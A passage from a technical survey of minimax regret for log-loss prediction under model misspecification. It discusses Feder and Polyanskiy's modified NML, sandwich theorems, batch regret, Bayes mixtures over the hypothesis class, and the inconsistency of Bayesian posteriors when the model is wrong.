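Their predictor is a modified NML. The expected regret of ordinary NML is about Γ_n − V/2 when there is one unknown mean, the true mean is well inside the permitted interval, and the source has variance V and no heavy tails. This equals the capacity if V is 1 and rises to Γ_n if V is 0, meaning the outcomes never vary.

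The first modification is to compute the likelihoods inside NML with a variance v slightly below 1. NML fits its mean to the sample average, and the outcomes lie a little closer to that average than to the true mean. Their squared deviations add up to (n − 1)V on average, compared with nV around the true mean. With variance v, the expected regret is about

Γ_n + (n/2) ln v + (V/2)·( (n − 1)/v − n ).

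Choosing v = 1 − 1/n makes the last bracket zero, so the regret no longer depends on V. The middle term is then about −½, which lowers the regret to C_n.

### Rare, enormous outcomes

This correction is not enough for heavy-tailed sources. Feder and Polyanskiy illustrate the problem with means between −b and b and a source that gives

- 0 with probability 1 − 1/(4b²n²),
- 2bn or −2bn with probability 1/(8b²n²) each.

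The source has mean 0 and variance 1. With b = 1 and n = 1,000, an outcome of ±2,000 occurs about once in four million draws, so about one sequence in 4,000 contains one. The average of such a sequence is 2 or −2, but the class allows no mean beyond ±1. NML therefore loses an extra n·1²/2 = 500 nats compared with a predictor whose mean could match the average. Since these sequences have probability 1/4,000, they add ⅛ nat to the expected extra loss.

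As n grows, the calculation gives a loss of ⅛ for every b, with or without the variance correction. The Jeffreys mixture, whose prior here is uniform over the interval, also contains no mean beyond the edge and loses the same ⅛. Both predictors therefore have expected regret C_n + ⅛ on this source, although both reach C_n on normal data with variance 1.

The outliers in this example get larger as n grows. For any fixed source with finite variance and a mean inside the interval, the loss from averages that fall outside the interval vanishes as the sample grows. As in the lower bounds for classification, the difficulty arises because the worst source is different at every sample size.

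Feder and Polyanskiy remove the loss by mixing the modified NML with a second distribution, which has a small weight λ. Under this second distribution, the outcomes vary around their average ȳ as they do in the model, but ȳ has a density proportional to exp(−α|ȳ|), where α is a positive constant. This density falls much more slowly than a bell curve. When a sequence has an average of 2, that average adds 2,000 nats to the loss of the best hypothesis (mean 0), but only 2α to the loss of the second distribution. With α = 1 and λ = 0.001, the learner's loss on these sequences is almost 2,000 nats lower than the best hypothesis's. On ordinary sequences, mixing adds 0.001 nats to the learner's loss.

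Finally, the predictor uses a set of means slightly larger than Θ, because when the true mean is at the edge of Θ, the sample average falls outside Θ about half the time. Extending the interval [−1, 1] by 0.01 at each end adds only 0.01 nats to the regret. If the true mean lies outside this larger set, the best hypothesis predicts so poorly that the second distribution alone gives the learner negative expected regret once n is large.

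Feder and Polyanskiy also state that their predictor's regret is at most Γ_n + o(1) on every individual sequence. Ordinary NML loses this property when its variance is lowered. If the average of a sequence lies inside Θ and its outcomes have variance V̂ around that average, the modified NML has regret of about C_n + V̂/2 against the best fit in hindsight. For V̂ = 3 this is one nat above Γ_n, and the second distribution, with its small weight, does not offset this excess. The theorem about i.i.d. sources is unaffected, because it compares the learner with θ* instead of the best fit in hindsight.

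### Why individual sequences cost more

The difference of d/2 between F_n and Γ_n might suggest that the learner benefits from knowing that the outcomes are independent. Feder and Polyanskiy note that allowing all exchangeable sources already raises F_n to Γ_n, which seems to support this. A source is exchangeable if every ordering of the same outcomes is equally likely, as when someone shuffles a fixed list of numbers.

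Moving from an i.i.d. source to a shuffled list arguably strengthens the comparator without weakening the learner. The distribution of a shuffled list determines every number on the list, so θ*, the best hypothesis for the source, is also the best fit in hindsight. Under an i.i.d. source, θ* still depends only on the distribution, so it cannot adapt to random variation in the sample.

We can test this explanation by keeping a well-specified i.i.d. source and changing only the comparator. As we saw in the previous section, the best fit in hindsight has a total loss that is on average d/2 nats lower than that of θ*, which equals the gap. Feder and Polyanskiy show that the minimax regret against this stronger comparator is below Γ_n by at most the smallest divergence between a Bayes mixture and NML. For the normal model with a uniform prior, that divergence shrinks as 1/√n.

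### A slightly larger class

Feder and Polyanskiy's second route to F_n applies to any kind of model but puts more restrictions on the sources. Let Θ_ε be the set of sources in Φ whose approximation error is at most ε. Suppose that Φ contains Θ, that all sources in Φ have densities with respect to a common measure, and that C_n(Φ)/n tends to zero. If ε_n is much larger than C_n(Φ)/n, meaning that their ratio grows without limit, then

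C_n(Θ) ≤ F_n(Θ, Φ) ≤ C_n(Θ_ε) + o(1), with ε = ε_n.

This is known as the sandwich theorem. It covers all i.i.d. sources over a finite alphabet, because their capacity grows only as ln n. The capacity of all i.i.d. sources on the real line is infinite, so the theorem does not apply to them and the normal theorem needed a separate proof.

The proof uses the formula for the worst-case prior. Let J(π) be the information minus the penalty under a prior π.

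1. F_n is not negative, so only priors with J(π) ≥ 0 matter. Their information is at most C_n(Φ), so their average penalty is too.
2. By Markov's inequality, the weight λ that such a prior gives to sources outside Θ_ε is at most C_n(Φ)/(nε), which tends to zero.
3. Split the prior into a near part inside Θ_ε and a far part outside it. Learning which part the source belongs to is worth at most h(λ) = −λ ln λ − (1 − λ) ln(1 − λ) nats, so J(π) ≤ (1 − λ)J(near) + λJ(far) + h(λ).
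4. J(far) is at most F_n(Θ, Φ), and J(near) is at most F_n(Θ, Θ_ε). Rearranging gives F_n(Θ, Φ) ≤ F_n(Θ, Θ_ε) + h(λ)/(1 − λ), using the upper limit on λ from the second step.
5. Dropping the penalty that remains inside Θ_ε raises the bound to C_n(Θ_ε).

For the coins between 0.25 and 0.75, with a million tosses and ε = 0.001, the enlarged interval is about 0.231 to 0.769. Its capacity is 0.08 nats above that of Θ, and the fourth step adds 0.04. F_n is therefore within about 0.12 nats of C_n, while C_n and Γ_n differ by half a nat. With only 1,000 tosses, no choice of ε gives a better bound than Γ_n.

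The theorem means that a learner can treat the problem as well-specified with a slightly larger class and use a standard predictor for that class. Feder and Polyanskiy note that sources far from Θ have almost no influence on the minimax regret.

The last step of the proof can make the upper bound loose when Θ has fewer dimensions than Φ. Suppose each outcome is 0, 1 or 2, Φ contains every distribution over these values, and Θ contains those that describe the number of heads in two tosses of a coin of any bias. Θ is then a curve in a two-dimensional set, and Θ_ε is a strip around it. The capacity of the strip exceeds that of the curve by about ½ ln(nε) plus a constant, and the theorem requires nε to grow faster than ln n. The gap between the upper bound and C_n(Θ) therefore grows without limit, although slowly, while Γ_n stays only half a nat above C_n(Θ).

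### When the upper bound is far from F_n

Feder and Polyanskiy give a more extreme example with infinitely many dimensions. Each outcome is an infinite sequence of independent normal random variables with variance 1, indexed by j = 0, 1, 2, and so on. In Φ, the mean at position j is between 0 and 2^(−j). In Θ, only the mean at position 0 can vary, and the others are zero.

The capacity of Θ, which has a single mean to learn, is about ½ ln n. A learner for Φ has to estimate more of the small means as data accumulate, and the capacity of Φ grows as (ln n)². With a million outcomes, Θ's capacity is about 5.5 nats and Φ's is at most 31. For any fixed ε, the capacity of Θ_ε also grows as (ln n)², because beyond some position all the means can vary together without the approximation error exceeding ε.

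Feder and Polyanskiy conclude only that the capacities of Θ and Θ_ε can grow at very different rates. Vituri and Feder treat the upper bound as an equality and conclude that F_n also grows as (ln n)². The theorem does not justify this step, and the conclusion is false because F_n cannot exceed Γ_n(Θ). In this example, Γ_n(Θ) is ln(1 + √(n/2π)), or about 6 nats for a million outcomes.

F_n equals C_n(Θ). A learner can use the optimal well-specified predictor at position 0 and forecast a mean of zero everywhere else. Every hypothesis in Θ also forecasts zero at the other positions, so the learner and the best hypothesis have equal losses there, whatever the true means are. At position 0, the true mean lies between 0 and 1, and the regret is at most C_n(Θ).

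The formula for the worst-case prior gives the same answer. A small mean m at one of the other positions can contribute at most nm²/2 nats of information on average, and its penalty is exactly nm²/2, so spreading the prior over such means gains nothing. The capacity of Θ_ε includes the information but not the penalty.

### An infinite cost

For some classes, misspecification makes an enormous difference. Feder and Polyanskiy give the example of all distributions on the nonnegative integers with mean at most 1. The capacity of this class is finite and grows roughly as √n, but F_n is infinite for i.i.d. sources.

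Even after a single outcome, no learner can keep its regret below a fixed limit for every source. A hypothesis can assign a large number y a probability of up to 1/y by putting the rest on 0. If the source always produces y, a learner that assigns y the probability q(y) has a regret of ln(1/(y·q(y))). Bounding this for every y would require q(y) to be at least a fixed positive multiple of 1/y. No distribution can satisfy this, since the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … is infinite.

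In the well-specified case, the source produces y with probability at most 1/y, so poor forecasts for very large numbers hardly matter. For instance, a learner that gives y the probability 2^(−y−1) has an expected regret of at most 2 ln 2, or 1.39 nats, on one outcome. Feder and Polyanskiy report that in the misspecified case F_n stays infinite even when sources at an infinite divergence from Θ are excluded. The source that always produces y is still allowed, because its approximation error is only ln y.

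### Bounds from covering the class

When a class is too complicated for an exact formula, researchers bound the regret by counting the distributions needed to approximate the class. Yang and Barron (1999) used this approach in *Information-theoretic determination of minimax rates of convergence* to find the rates of density estimation from metric entropy alone.

The upper bounds rest on a simple calculation, which also works under misspecification. Suppose that for every source in Φ, one of N distributions has an expected loss at most δ above that of θ*. An equal mixture of the N distributions gives every sequence at least 1/N of the probability that this one gives it. The mixture's expected regret is therefore at most

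ln N + nδ.

For normal distributions with variance 1 and a mean between 0 and 1, one can use 17 evenly spaced means, including 0 and 1. If the true mean is in the interval, one of the 17 is within 1/32 of it, and δ is at most 0.0005, whatever the shape of the source. If the true mean is outside, the nearest end is θ* itself. With 1,000 outcomes, the bound is 3.3 nats for every i.i.d. source with finite variance. The bound has the right leading term, ½ ln n, but exceeds both C_n (about 2.0) and Γ_n (about 2.6).

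The calculation requires only that the N distributions predict almost as well as θ*, not that they be close to the sources. *On Information-Theoretic Determination of Misspecified Rates of Convergence* (Weinberger and Feder, 2022) builds this idea into "projected" covering and packing entropies, which depend on how the possible sources project onto the hypothesis class. The paper uses these entropies to derive upper and lower bounds on the minimax expected regret.

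An upper bound on Γ_n also limits F_n, for any Φ. *Universal coding, intrinsic volumes, and metric complexity* gives such a bound for normal observations whose vector of means lies in a general set A. In this 2023 work, the regret is at most

w_A(r) + ln N(A, r)

for every radius r. N(A, r) is the number of balls of radius r needed to cover A, and w_A(r) measures how strongly random noise can pull the fitted means within one ball. For outcomes without inputs, Jia and colleagues bound Γ_n by square-root entropy. Bounds of this kind do not use any restriction on the sources, so they can't show how much smaller F_n is than Γ_n.

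### Outcomes with inputs

In many problems the learner forecasts a label after seeing an input. Vituri and Feder extend the formula for the worst-case prior to this case, assuming that the inputs are i.i.d. from a known distribution. If each label depends only on its own input, the minimax regret is

max over π of [ I(φ; Yⁿ | Xⁿ) − n·E_π D(P_φ‖Θ) ],

where Xⁿ stands for the inputs, and the information and approximation error are averages over them.

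Suppose, for example, that the inputs A and B are equally likely and each has its own coin for generating labels, while every hypothesis in Θ uses the same coin for both. If A's coin has a 0.9 probability of heads and B's has 0.1, the best shared coin is fair, and the approximation error is 0.368 nats per example, or 368 nats over 1,000 examples. The 1,000 labels contain at most about 5.7 nats of information about the two coins, so the worst-case prior gives this pair of coins less than 2% of its weight.

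If a label may also depend on earlier inputs and labels, the formula uses directed information, which sums what each new label reveals about the source given everything the learner has seen so far, and the result is still exact. If labels can also depend on future inputs, Vituri and Feder prove only a lower bound, because the learner has to make each forecast before those inputs arrive. For example, if each label indicates whether the next input is A, someone with the complete list of inputs could predict every label except the last, but the labels can look like fair coin tosses to an online learner.

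Assuming that the learner knows the input distribution is a strong assumption, so *Minimax Regret Rates for Prediction under Log Loss via Information Geometry*, by Weinberger and Feder, also studies the case where it is unknown. They bound the additional regret by the entropy of the set of possible input distributions, using a distance that depends on how sensitive the predictions are to the inputs.

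### Comparing models

Feder and Polyanskiy propose using F_n to choose between models. The minimum description length principle represents each model by one distribution and compares the total log-loss of these distributions. The standard choices of distribution assume either that the model is correct or that the data can be any sequence. Feder and Polyanskiy instead suggest using a predictor that is nearly optimal for all i.i.d. sources, which they expect to make the comparison more robust to outliers.

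The heavy-tailed example gives this some support. When one of the 1,000 outcomes is an outlier of 2,000, NML's log-loss on the sequence is about 490 nats higher than that of the predictor with the heavier-tailed component. A difference of that size could easily decide which model wins. However, Feder and Polyanskiy did not test the proposal on data, and so far the normal model is the only one with a predictor proved to reach C_n + o(1) on all i.i.d. sources over the real line.

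### Questions from 2021

Vituri and Feder's 2026 results settle only some of the open problems that Feder and Polyanskiy listed at the end of their paper. One problem was whether a Bayes mixture could match the modified NML in the normal model. Vituri and Feder's formula, discussed in the next section, implies that a mixture of the hypotheses in Θ cannot, because its worst-case regret approaches Γ_n when the sources may have arbitrarily small variance. It is still unknown whether a predictor of any kind needs tails heavier than those of a normal distribution.

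Feder and Polyanskiy also asked for an extension of the normal theorem to exponential families and other smooth models. For finite alphabets, the sandwich theorem already provides one when C_n(Θ_ε) approaches C_n(Θ), as it does for coins whose bias lies in an interval. For most other smooth models, the known bounds only place F_n between C_n and Γ_n. Vituri and Feder's results for mixtures give the regret of a restricted learner, which can be larger than F_n.

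The remaining questions concern all i.i.d. sources. It is not known how quickly F_n approaches C_n in the normal model, or whether that model has a unique optimal predictor. No known class has a finite F_n that grows faster than C_n.

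## Predicting the next outcome, and predictors built only from the hypothesis class

The regret bounds of the last two sections apply to losses summed over a whole sequence. When a training sample is already available, the loss on one new outcome usually matters more. Averaging all the forecasts that the learner would have made along the sample converts a regret bound into a bound on this loss. For a smooth model with d parameters, the resulting excess risk is about (d ln n)/(2n). Mourtada and Gaïffas trace the factor of ln n to the early forecasts in the average, which use only a small part of the sample. Studying the final forecast directly avoids this factor.

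### An exact calculation for the normal model

Let the model contain all normal distributions with variance 1, and let the data come from any distribution with mean θ* and variance τ². Suppose the learner forecasts with a normal distribution centred on the sample average ȳ, with variance s². The new outcome is independent of ȳ, so their expected squared distance is τ² + τ²/n. Subtracting the risk of θ* from the learner's gives

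expected excess risk = ½ ln s² + (τ²/2)·( (1 + 1/n)/s² − 1 ).

The plug-in predictor has s² = 1 and pays τ²/(2n), as we found for maximum likelihood. With s² = 1 + 1/n, the bracket is zero and the excess risk is

½ ln(1 + 1/n),

whatever the variance or shape of the true distribution. If τ² is 9 and n is 100, the plug-in predictor pays 0.045 nats, while the wider forecast pays about 0.005.

The wider forecast, N(ȳ, 1 + 1/n), is the prediction of a Bayes mixture with a uniform prior over all means. Mourtada and Gaïffas proved that no learner has a lower worst-case excess risk over all distributions with finite variance. This holds because no learner can guarantee an excess risk below ½ ln(1 + 1/n) even when the data have variance 1. Misspecification therefore does not increase the minimax excess risk for this model at any sample size. The bound for their sample minmax predictor is twice as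 large.

The mixture does well even though its posterior distribution, the updated weighting of the means, is too narrow. The posterior has variance 1/n, but with τ² = 9 the sample average ȳ has variance 9/n around the true mean. Raising the forecast's variance from 1 to 1 + 1/n adds about 1/(2n) to the expected loss but removes about τ²/(2n), because spread-out data often land in the tails. This reduction cancels the loss due to the error in ȳ. When the data are less spread out than the model, the mixture does worse than the plug-in predictor. For τ² = ¼, its excess loss is about four times as large.

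### The same cancellation in other models

A similar cancellation occurs in any smooth model. With one parameter, the posterior is eventually close to a normal distribution around θ̂ with variance 1/(nJ), where J is again the expected curvature of the log-loss. Averaging p_θ(y) over it gives

p_θ̂(y) + p″(y)/(2nJ),

where primes denote derivatives with respect to θ. Compared with the plug-in forecast, the average therefore lowers the log-loss by about p″/(2nJp). As we saw for maximum likelihood, the expected value of p″/p is K − J, so the expected gain from averaging is (K/J − 1)/(2n). With d parameters it is

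(tr(J⁻¹K) − d)/(2n).

Subtracting this from the plug-in predictor's excess risk, tr(J⁻¹K)/(2n), gives the mixture's excess risk, d/(2n), which to this order does not depend on the true distribution.

The argument applies to a fixed true distribution that meets the same conditions on θ* as the formula for the plug-in predictor. The sample must also be large enough to make the posterior narrow, and how large depends on the distribution. In the logistic regression problem with left and right inputs, J for the first coefficient is about 0.00000003. The posterior standard deviation of that coefficient falls to 1 only after about 34 million examples, so the expansion is not useful for smaller samples.

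### The minimax excess risk

A learner that doesn't know the true distribution needs a guarantee for every source in Φ. Let B_n(Θ, Φ) be the minimax expected excess risk for the nth outcome after training on the first n − 1. Vituri and Feder call this the batch regret and show that

B_n(Θ, Φ) = max over π of [ I(φ; Y_n | Yⁿ⁻¹) − E_π D(P_φ‖Θ) ].

The first term is the information that the new outcome gives about the source beyond what the training sample gave. The second is the average approximation error under the prior π. The derivation follows the same three steps as the one for total regret, and the optimal predictor is again a Bayes mixture over Φ. If Φ equals Θ, the second term is zero and the maximum is the conditional capacity, which we write as B_n(Θ).

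The penalty sometimes makes B_n(Θ, Φ) easy to calculate. Suppose Θ contains every distribution over six symbols, and the only other sources in Φ also produce a seventh. These sources have infinite approximation error, so the worst-case prior gives them no weight, and B_n(Θ, Φ) equals B_n(Θ), which is about 5/(2n). If each outcome comes with an input, the same formula holds conditional on all the inputs, provided the learner knows the inputs' distribution.

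For most classes there is no closed form, so Vituri and Feder adapted the Arimoto–Blahut algorithm from the previous section. The batch version starts from a uniform prior on a fine grid of sources. In each round it forms the predictor Q(y_n | yⁿ⁻¹) by dividing the mixture's probability for all n outcomes by its probability for the first n − 1. It then reweights the sources as before, but uses each source's excess risk on the nth outcome, multiplied by a step size, instead of its total regret. It stops when the average excess risk under the prior is close enough to the largest excess risk for any source.

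This stopping rule works because no prior can give an average above the maximum in the formula, and no predictor can have a worst case below the minimax value. The reweighting quickly removes weight from sources far outside Θ. For example, if Θ contains the coins between 0.25 and 0.75, a coin that always lands heads has an approximation error of 0.288 nats. After 999 tosses, the predictor has almost no loss on this coin, so a reweighting with a step size of 1 reduces the coin's weight by about a quarter before rescaling.

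### Results for coins

Vituri and Feder ran the algorithm for this class and compared the well-specified problem with two others. In one, the source can be any coin. In the other, Θ and Φ both equal a slightly larger interval, which runs from 0.173 to 0.827 for n = 100 and from 0.223 to 0.777 for n = 1,000.

| Hypothesis class Θ | Sources Φ | Excess risk, n = 100 | Excess risk, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
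| 0.25 to 0.75 | The same coins | 0.8710/2n | 0.9798/2n |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | All coins | 0.8728/2n | 0.9816/2n |
| The larger interval | The same coins | 0.9171/2n | 0.9837/2n |
| All coins | All coins | 0.9908/2n | 1.0027/2n |

At n = 1,000, misspecification raises the minimax excess risk by less than 0.2%, or about a millionth of a nat. The increase is a little larger for a narrower class. For coins whose probability of heads is between ⅓ and ⅔, *Universal Batch Learning Under The Misspecification Setting* reports an increase from 0.7828/2n to 0.7869/2n at n = 100, or about 0.5%.

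These figures also bound the weight the worst-case prior puts on coins far outside Θ. By the same argument as for total regret, the prior at n = 1,000 puts at most about 0.016% of its weight on coins at least as far outside Θ as one with a 0.9 probability of heads.

The optimal forecasts also change little when the source can lie outside Θ. Suppose Θ contains the coins whose probability of heads is between 0.01 and 0.99, and 99 tosses have produced no heads. The best well-specified predictor gives heads a probability of about 1.4% on the next toss. If the source can be any coin, the best predictor gives 1.2%. When Θ contains all coins, the figure is 0.5%, so the hypothesis class affects the forecast much more than the set of sources does.

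### Does the batch sandwich bound say anything?

Vituri and Feder explain the coin results with a batch version of the sandwich theorem. Let Θ_ε again contain the sources in Φ with an approximation error of at most ε. If B_n(Φ) tends to zero and ε is much larger than B_n(Φ), then

B_n(Θ) ≤ B_n(Θ, Φ) ≤ B_n(Θ_ε) + o(1).

In the theorem for total regret, the error term shrinks to zero, so it is small compared with regret that grows as ln n. Here the excess risk is itself about d/(2n), and an additive o(1) error allows it to tend to zero arbitrarily slowly.

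In the proof, the error is h(λ)/(1 − λ), where λ is at most B_n(Φ)/ε and h is the entropy function from the earlier theorem. For the coins with n = 1,000, Vituri and Feder's choice of ε is 0.002. The limit on λ is then 0.25 and the error is 0.75 nats, about 1,500 times the excess risk it is supposed to bound. Even if ε is raised to 0.288, where Θ_ε already includes every coin, the error is still 26 times the excess risk. This ratio is roughly ln(2nε)/ε, so it grows with n.

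A simpler argument gives a better bound for this example. The penalty is never negative, so B_n(Θ, Φ) cannot exceed B_n(Φ). At n = 1,000, this places B_n(Θ, Φ) between 0.9798/(2n) and 1.0027/(2n). Both bounds approach 1/(2n) as n grows, so misspecification does not change the leading term.

This argument is weaker when Θ has fewer dimensions than Φ. In the earlier example where Θ describes the number of heads in two tosses, the limits are about 1/(2n) and 1/n, and the sandwich theorem cannot narrow the gap between them.

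The proof is loose because it bounds what the new outcome reveals about whether the source is near Θ or far from it by h(λ), the entire uncertainty about this question. For a fixed prior, all n outcomes together reveal at most h(λ), so an average outcome reveals at most h(λ)/n, which would be small enough. A useful theorem would have to show that the final outcome reveals no more than an average one.

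### Mixtures over the hypothesis class

The optimal predictor averages over Φ, which may be far too large to work with. In practice, people usually average over Θ. Vituri and Feder therefore study learners whose probability for the whole sequence must have the form

Q(yⁿ) = ∫ π₀(θ) P_θ(yⁿ) dθ,

where π₀ is a prior on Θ. Such a learner is still improper. The minimax total regret has the same formula as before, with one more term inside the maximum over priors on Φ. This term is the smallest KL divergence from the unrestricted mixture to a mixture over Θ.

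For smooth models with i.i.d. data, they derive the approximation

(d/2) ln(n/2π) + ln ∫ |I(θ)|^½ dθ + ½ max over P in Φ of [ ln(|J|/|I(θ*)|) − tr(J⁻¹K) ] + o(1),

where I(θ) is the Fisher information and the prior is Jeffreys's. The first two terms are the individual-sequence regret Γ_n(Θ). The ratio of J to I(θ*) is the curvature effect that Takeuchi and Barron removed by enlarging the family. The trace term is the advantage of the best fit in hindsight over θ*. In a well-specified model, the bracket equals −d and the formula gives the capacity C_n(Θ).

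In exponential families, J equals I(θ*) and only the trace remains. Regret is then largest for the sources whose outcomes vary least. For the normal model with variance 1, the regret is Γ_n − τ²/2, as it is for NML, so it rises from C_n at τ² = 1 to Γ_n as τ² falls to zero. Vituri and Feder obtain values between these two using Poisson sources, whose variance equals their mean. If Φ contains the normal model and all Poisson distributions with mean at least ¼, the formula gives a regret of C_n plus three-eighths of a nat.

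A short argument confirms the upper end of this range without any expansion. Suppose the source always produces the same number m, and m lies in an interval of length V that contains all the permitted means. The mixture's regret is then −ln ∫ π₀(θ) exp(−n(m − θ)²/2) dθ. By Jensen's inequality, the uniform average of this regret over m is, for every prior, at least ½ ln(n/2π) + ln V, the asymptotic value of Γ_n. Feder and Polyanskiy's predictor reaches C_n for the same sources, so averaging only over Θ adds half a nat of regret here.

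The τ² term in the total regret comes entirely from the first outcome, so it is consistent with the exact calculation, in which the excess risk on a new outcome did not depend on τ². With a uniform prior over a wide interval, the first forecast has a density of about 1/V near the mean, and its regret is ln V − ½ ln 2π − τ²/2. After i outcomes, the regret on the next is ½ ln(1 + 1/i), and these terms add up to exactly ½ ln n from the second outcome to the nth. The total is Γ_n − τ²/2, which matches the formula. A mixture over Θ can therefore have a higher total regret than necessary and still predict very well once it has some data.

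If a learner trains on n outcomes and then forecasts l more, updating after each, the same sums give a total regret of ½ ln(1 + l/n) on the new outcomes, or about 0.35 nats if l equals n. Vituri and Feder obtain the corresponding expression for distributions over a finite alphabet, with d parameters instead of one.

### Sources with memory

Dependence between outcomes can also make a source unusually regular. Vituri and Feder let Θ be all coins and Φ the two-state Markov chains, in which the probability of heads depends on the previous toss. Consider a chain that switches between heads and tails with probability s. The best coin is fair for every s, and the mixture's regret is about

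C_n + ½ − (1 − s)/(2s).

If s is ½, the tosses are independent and the regret is C_n. As s approaches 1, the sequence alternates almost perfectly, the share of heads hardly varies, and the penalty approaches half a nat, or ½ log e in general units. The fair coin is then nearly the best fit in hindsight for every sequence the source is likely to produce, as with the shuffled list. If s is 0.1, the chain produces long runs and the regret is about 4 nats below C_n, because the mixture, unlike the fair coin, can adapt to an uneven share of heads.

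For larger Markov models, Vituri and Feder bound the penalty by half a nat per parameter, again when the source is a Markov chain with longer memory than the hypotheses.

### From one source to all sources

The formula with J and K comes from fixing one source, letting n grow, and then taking the maximum over sources. This is valid for finitely many sources, because some n is large enough for all of them, but with infinitely many there may be no such n. Feder and Polyanskiy's heavy-tailed source is a counterexample to the formula. It has variance 1 at every sample size, but the uniform mixture's regret is C_n + ⅛, whereas the formula gives C_n.

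A larger problem arises when the best hypothesis is at the edge of the class. Suppose the permitted means run from −1 to 1 and the true mean is 1.5. The best hypothesis is at 1, and only hypotheses within about 2/n of it predict almost as well. A uniform prior gives these very little weight. With 1,000 outcomes, the mixture's regret is about 6.9 nats, while Γ_n is 3.3. The regret's leading term is ln n instead of ½ ln n, so the excess risk on a new outcome is about 1/n, twice the usual value. Vituri and Feder state their expansion for the interior of Θ, but in their example every coin outside the interval has its best hypothesis at an endpoint.

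Changing the prior fixes this. A mixture that gives weight *a* to a hypothesis has regret of at most ln(1/*a*) against that hypothesis. Putting 5% of the prior on each endpoint of the interval therefore limits the regret to 3.0 nats whenever the true mean lies outside the interval, and adds about 0.1 nats when it lies well inside.

Vituri and Feder computed the regret numerically for mixtures over coins whose probability of heads is between 0.25 and 0.75. When the source could be any coin, they found a total regret about 0.3 bits (0.2 nats) above C_n and described the excess as a fixed constant. The prior their algorithm found matched the optimal prior for the well-specified problem.

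But a different prior shrinks the excess. With 10,000 tosses, the prior can put 3.7% of its weight on each end coin and spread the rest according to Jeffreys's prior. The regret is then at most about 3.31 nats for coins outside the interval, and about the same for coins well inside it. Near the ends, the extra weight more than makes up for the missing half of the bell curve. Since C_n is about 3.23 nats, the excess is 0.08 nats, or 0.11 bits, and it tends to zero as n grows.

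Vituri and Feder's algorithm could miss such a prior because it updates π₀ without solving for the best mixture. After each update of the prior on Φ, it copies the part inside Θ and rescales it.

The batch expansion has the same weakness. For mixtures over Θ with Jeffreys's prior, Vituri and Feder give the minimax excess risk as

(d/2) ln(1 + 1/n) + (1/(4n²)) · max over P of tr( J⁻¹KJ⁻¹ ∇² ln(|I|/|J|) ) + o(1/n²).

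(Their theorem is printed with the inverse of J⁻¹KJ⁻¹, but the proof gives this form.) They conclude that misspecification affects only the second term. This holds for a fixed source, and in exponential families the term is zero because I and J are equal. In other models, some sources have a J close to zero or a very large K, so the coefficient of 1/n² may be unbounded over all i.i.d. distributions. If so, no single n makes the second term small for every source.

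So far, guarantees that hold for all sources have come from arguments that don't use expansions. One guarantee comes from the exact calculation for the normal model. Another is a bound of about d/n for the sample minmax predictor, which holds for the normal model and for distributions over a finite alphabet. Mourtada and Gaïffas leave open which other models and priors give a Bayes mixture a similar uniform guarantee.

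## Bayesian inference when the model is wrong

The last two sections dealt with the forecasts of a Bayes mixture, but many users of Bayesian inference care just as much about the posterior, the updated weighting of the hypotheses. They use it to judge which hypotheses are good and how uncertain the answer is. Under misspecification, a mixture can forecast well under log-loss even though its posterior favours bad hypotheses.

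### Where the posterior settles

The posterior weight of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave the data. On average, each observation raises the log ratio of θ*'s weight to another hypothesis's weight by the difference between their risks. In a finite class with a single best hypothesis, the weight of all the others therefore falls exponentially. Robert Berk studied this convergence in 1966. In 2006, Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart showed that it extends to much larger classes under conditions stricter than those for a well-specified model.

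When two hypotheses are equally good, the posterior can still strongly favour one of them. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) discusses a class of two coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.2 and 0.8, when the true coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by 4, and each tail divides them by 4, so 55 heads in 100 tosses multiply the odds by about a million. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives a lead of at least 10, for heads or tails, about 37% of the time.

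Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in 2012 that, in smooth misspecified models, the posterior is approximately normal around the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, with covariance J⁻¹/n. But θ̂ has the sandwich covariance J⁻¹KJ⁻¹/n, and *Variational bagging* (2025) points out that credible sets therefore generally have the wrong coverage. A 95% credible interval holds 95% of the posterior weight, and its coverage is the share of samples for which it contains θ*.

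Suppose someone fits a Poisson distribution to 100 counts from a geometric distribution with mean 4. The Poisson model implies a variance of 4, so the posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of 0.2. The counts actually have a variance of 20, and their average has a standard deviation of 0.45. The 95% interval therefore contains the true mean only about 62% of the time. Fitting the geometric model to Poisson counts makes the interval too wide, with coverage of about 99.999%. More data does not correct the coverage in either case, because both standard deviations shrink as 1/√n.

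*Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) reports that credible sets can be overconfident or too cautious in models with several levels as well. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), the coverage of credible sets can be arbitrarily far from the stated level. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) establishes the normal approximation to the posterior without the usual technical smoothness assumptions when the log-likelihood is concave in the parameter and the prior is log-concave.

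### A classification problem that Bayes never solves

In a large enough class, the posterior may never settle on θ*. Grünwald and Langford proved this in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (first presented in 2004, published in full in 2007). They turn each classifier into a set of distributions by assuming it errs with the same probability at every input, and put a prior on both the classifier and this error rate. Under log-loss, the best hypothesis is then the most accurate classifier paired with its true error rate, provided that rate is below ½.

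The class contains one good classifier and an infinite list of bad ones. In an illustrative version, the good classifier errs on a random 20% of examples. The bad classifiers are all correct on the 40% of examples that are easy and guess independently at random on the other 60%, so each has an error rate of 30%. The kth bad classifier has a prior weight of roughly 1/k.

After 100 examples, about 60 have been hard. About one bad classifier in 2⁶⁰ has guessed all 60 correctly, so the first such classifier on the list has a prior weight of about 2⁻⁶⁰. This adds 60 bits to its description (a bit is ln 2 nats), but it has no errors to describe. The good classifier has made about 20 errors and has a log-loss of about 72 bits, so the posterior favours the lucky classifier by a factor of about 2¹², or 4,000. The lucky classifier will soon make errors, but by then another one further down the list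 will have a perfect record. After 200 examples, the factor is about 2²⁴.

Let the good classifier have error rate μ and the bad ones μ′, and let H(μ) be the entropy, in bits, of a coin with bias μ. For every μ below ½ and every μ′ with μ ≤ μ′ < H(μ)/2, Grünwald and Langford constructed a problem in which the most probable classifier has error rate μ′ with probability at least 1 − 3exp(−2√n) for all large n. The same holds for the minimum description length principle, and the full Bayesian vote does no better in the limit. The gap between μ′ and μ is largest at μ = 0.2, where it can approach 0.16.

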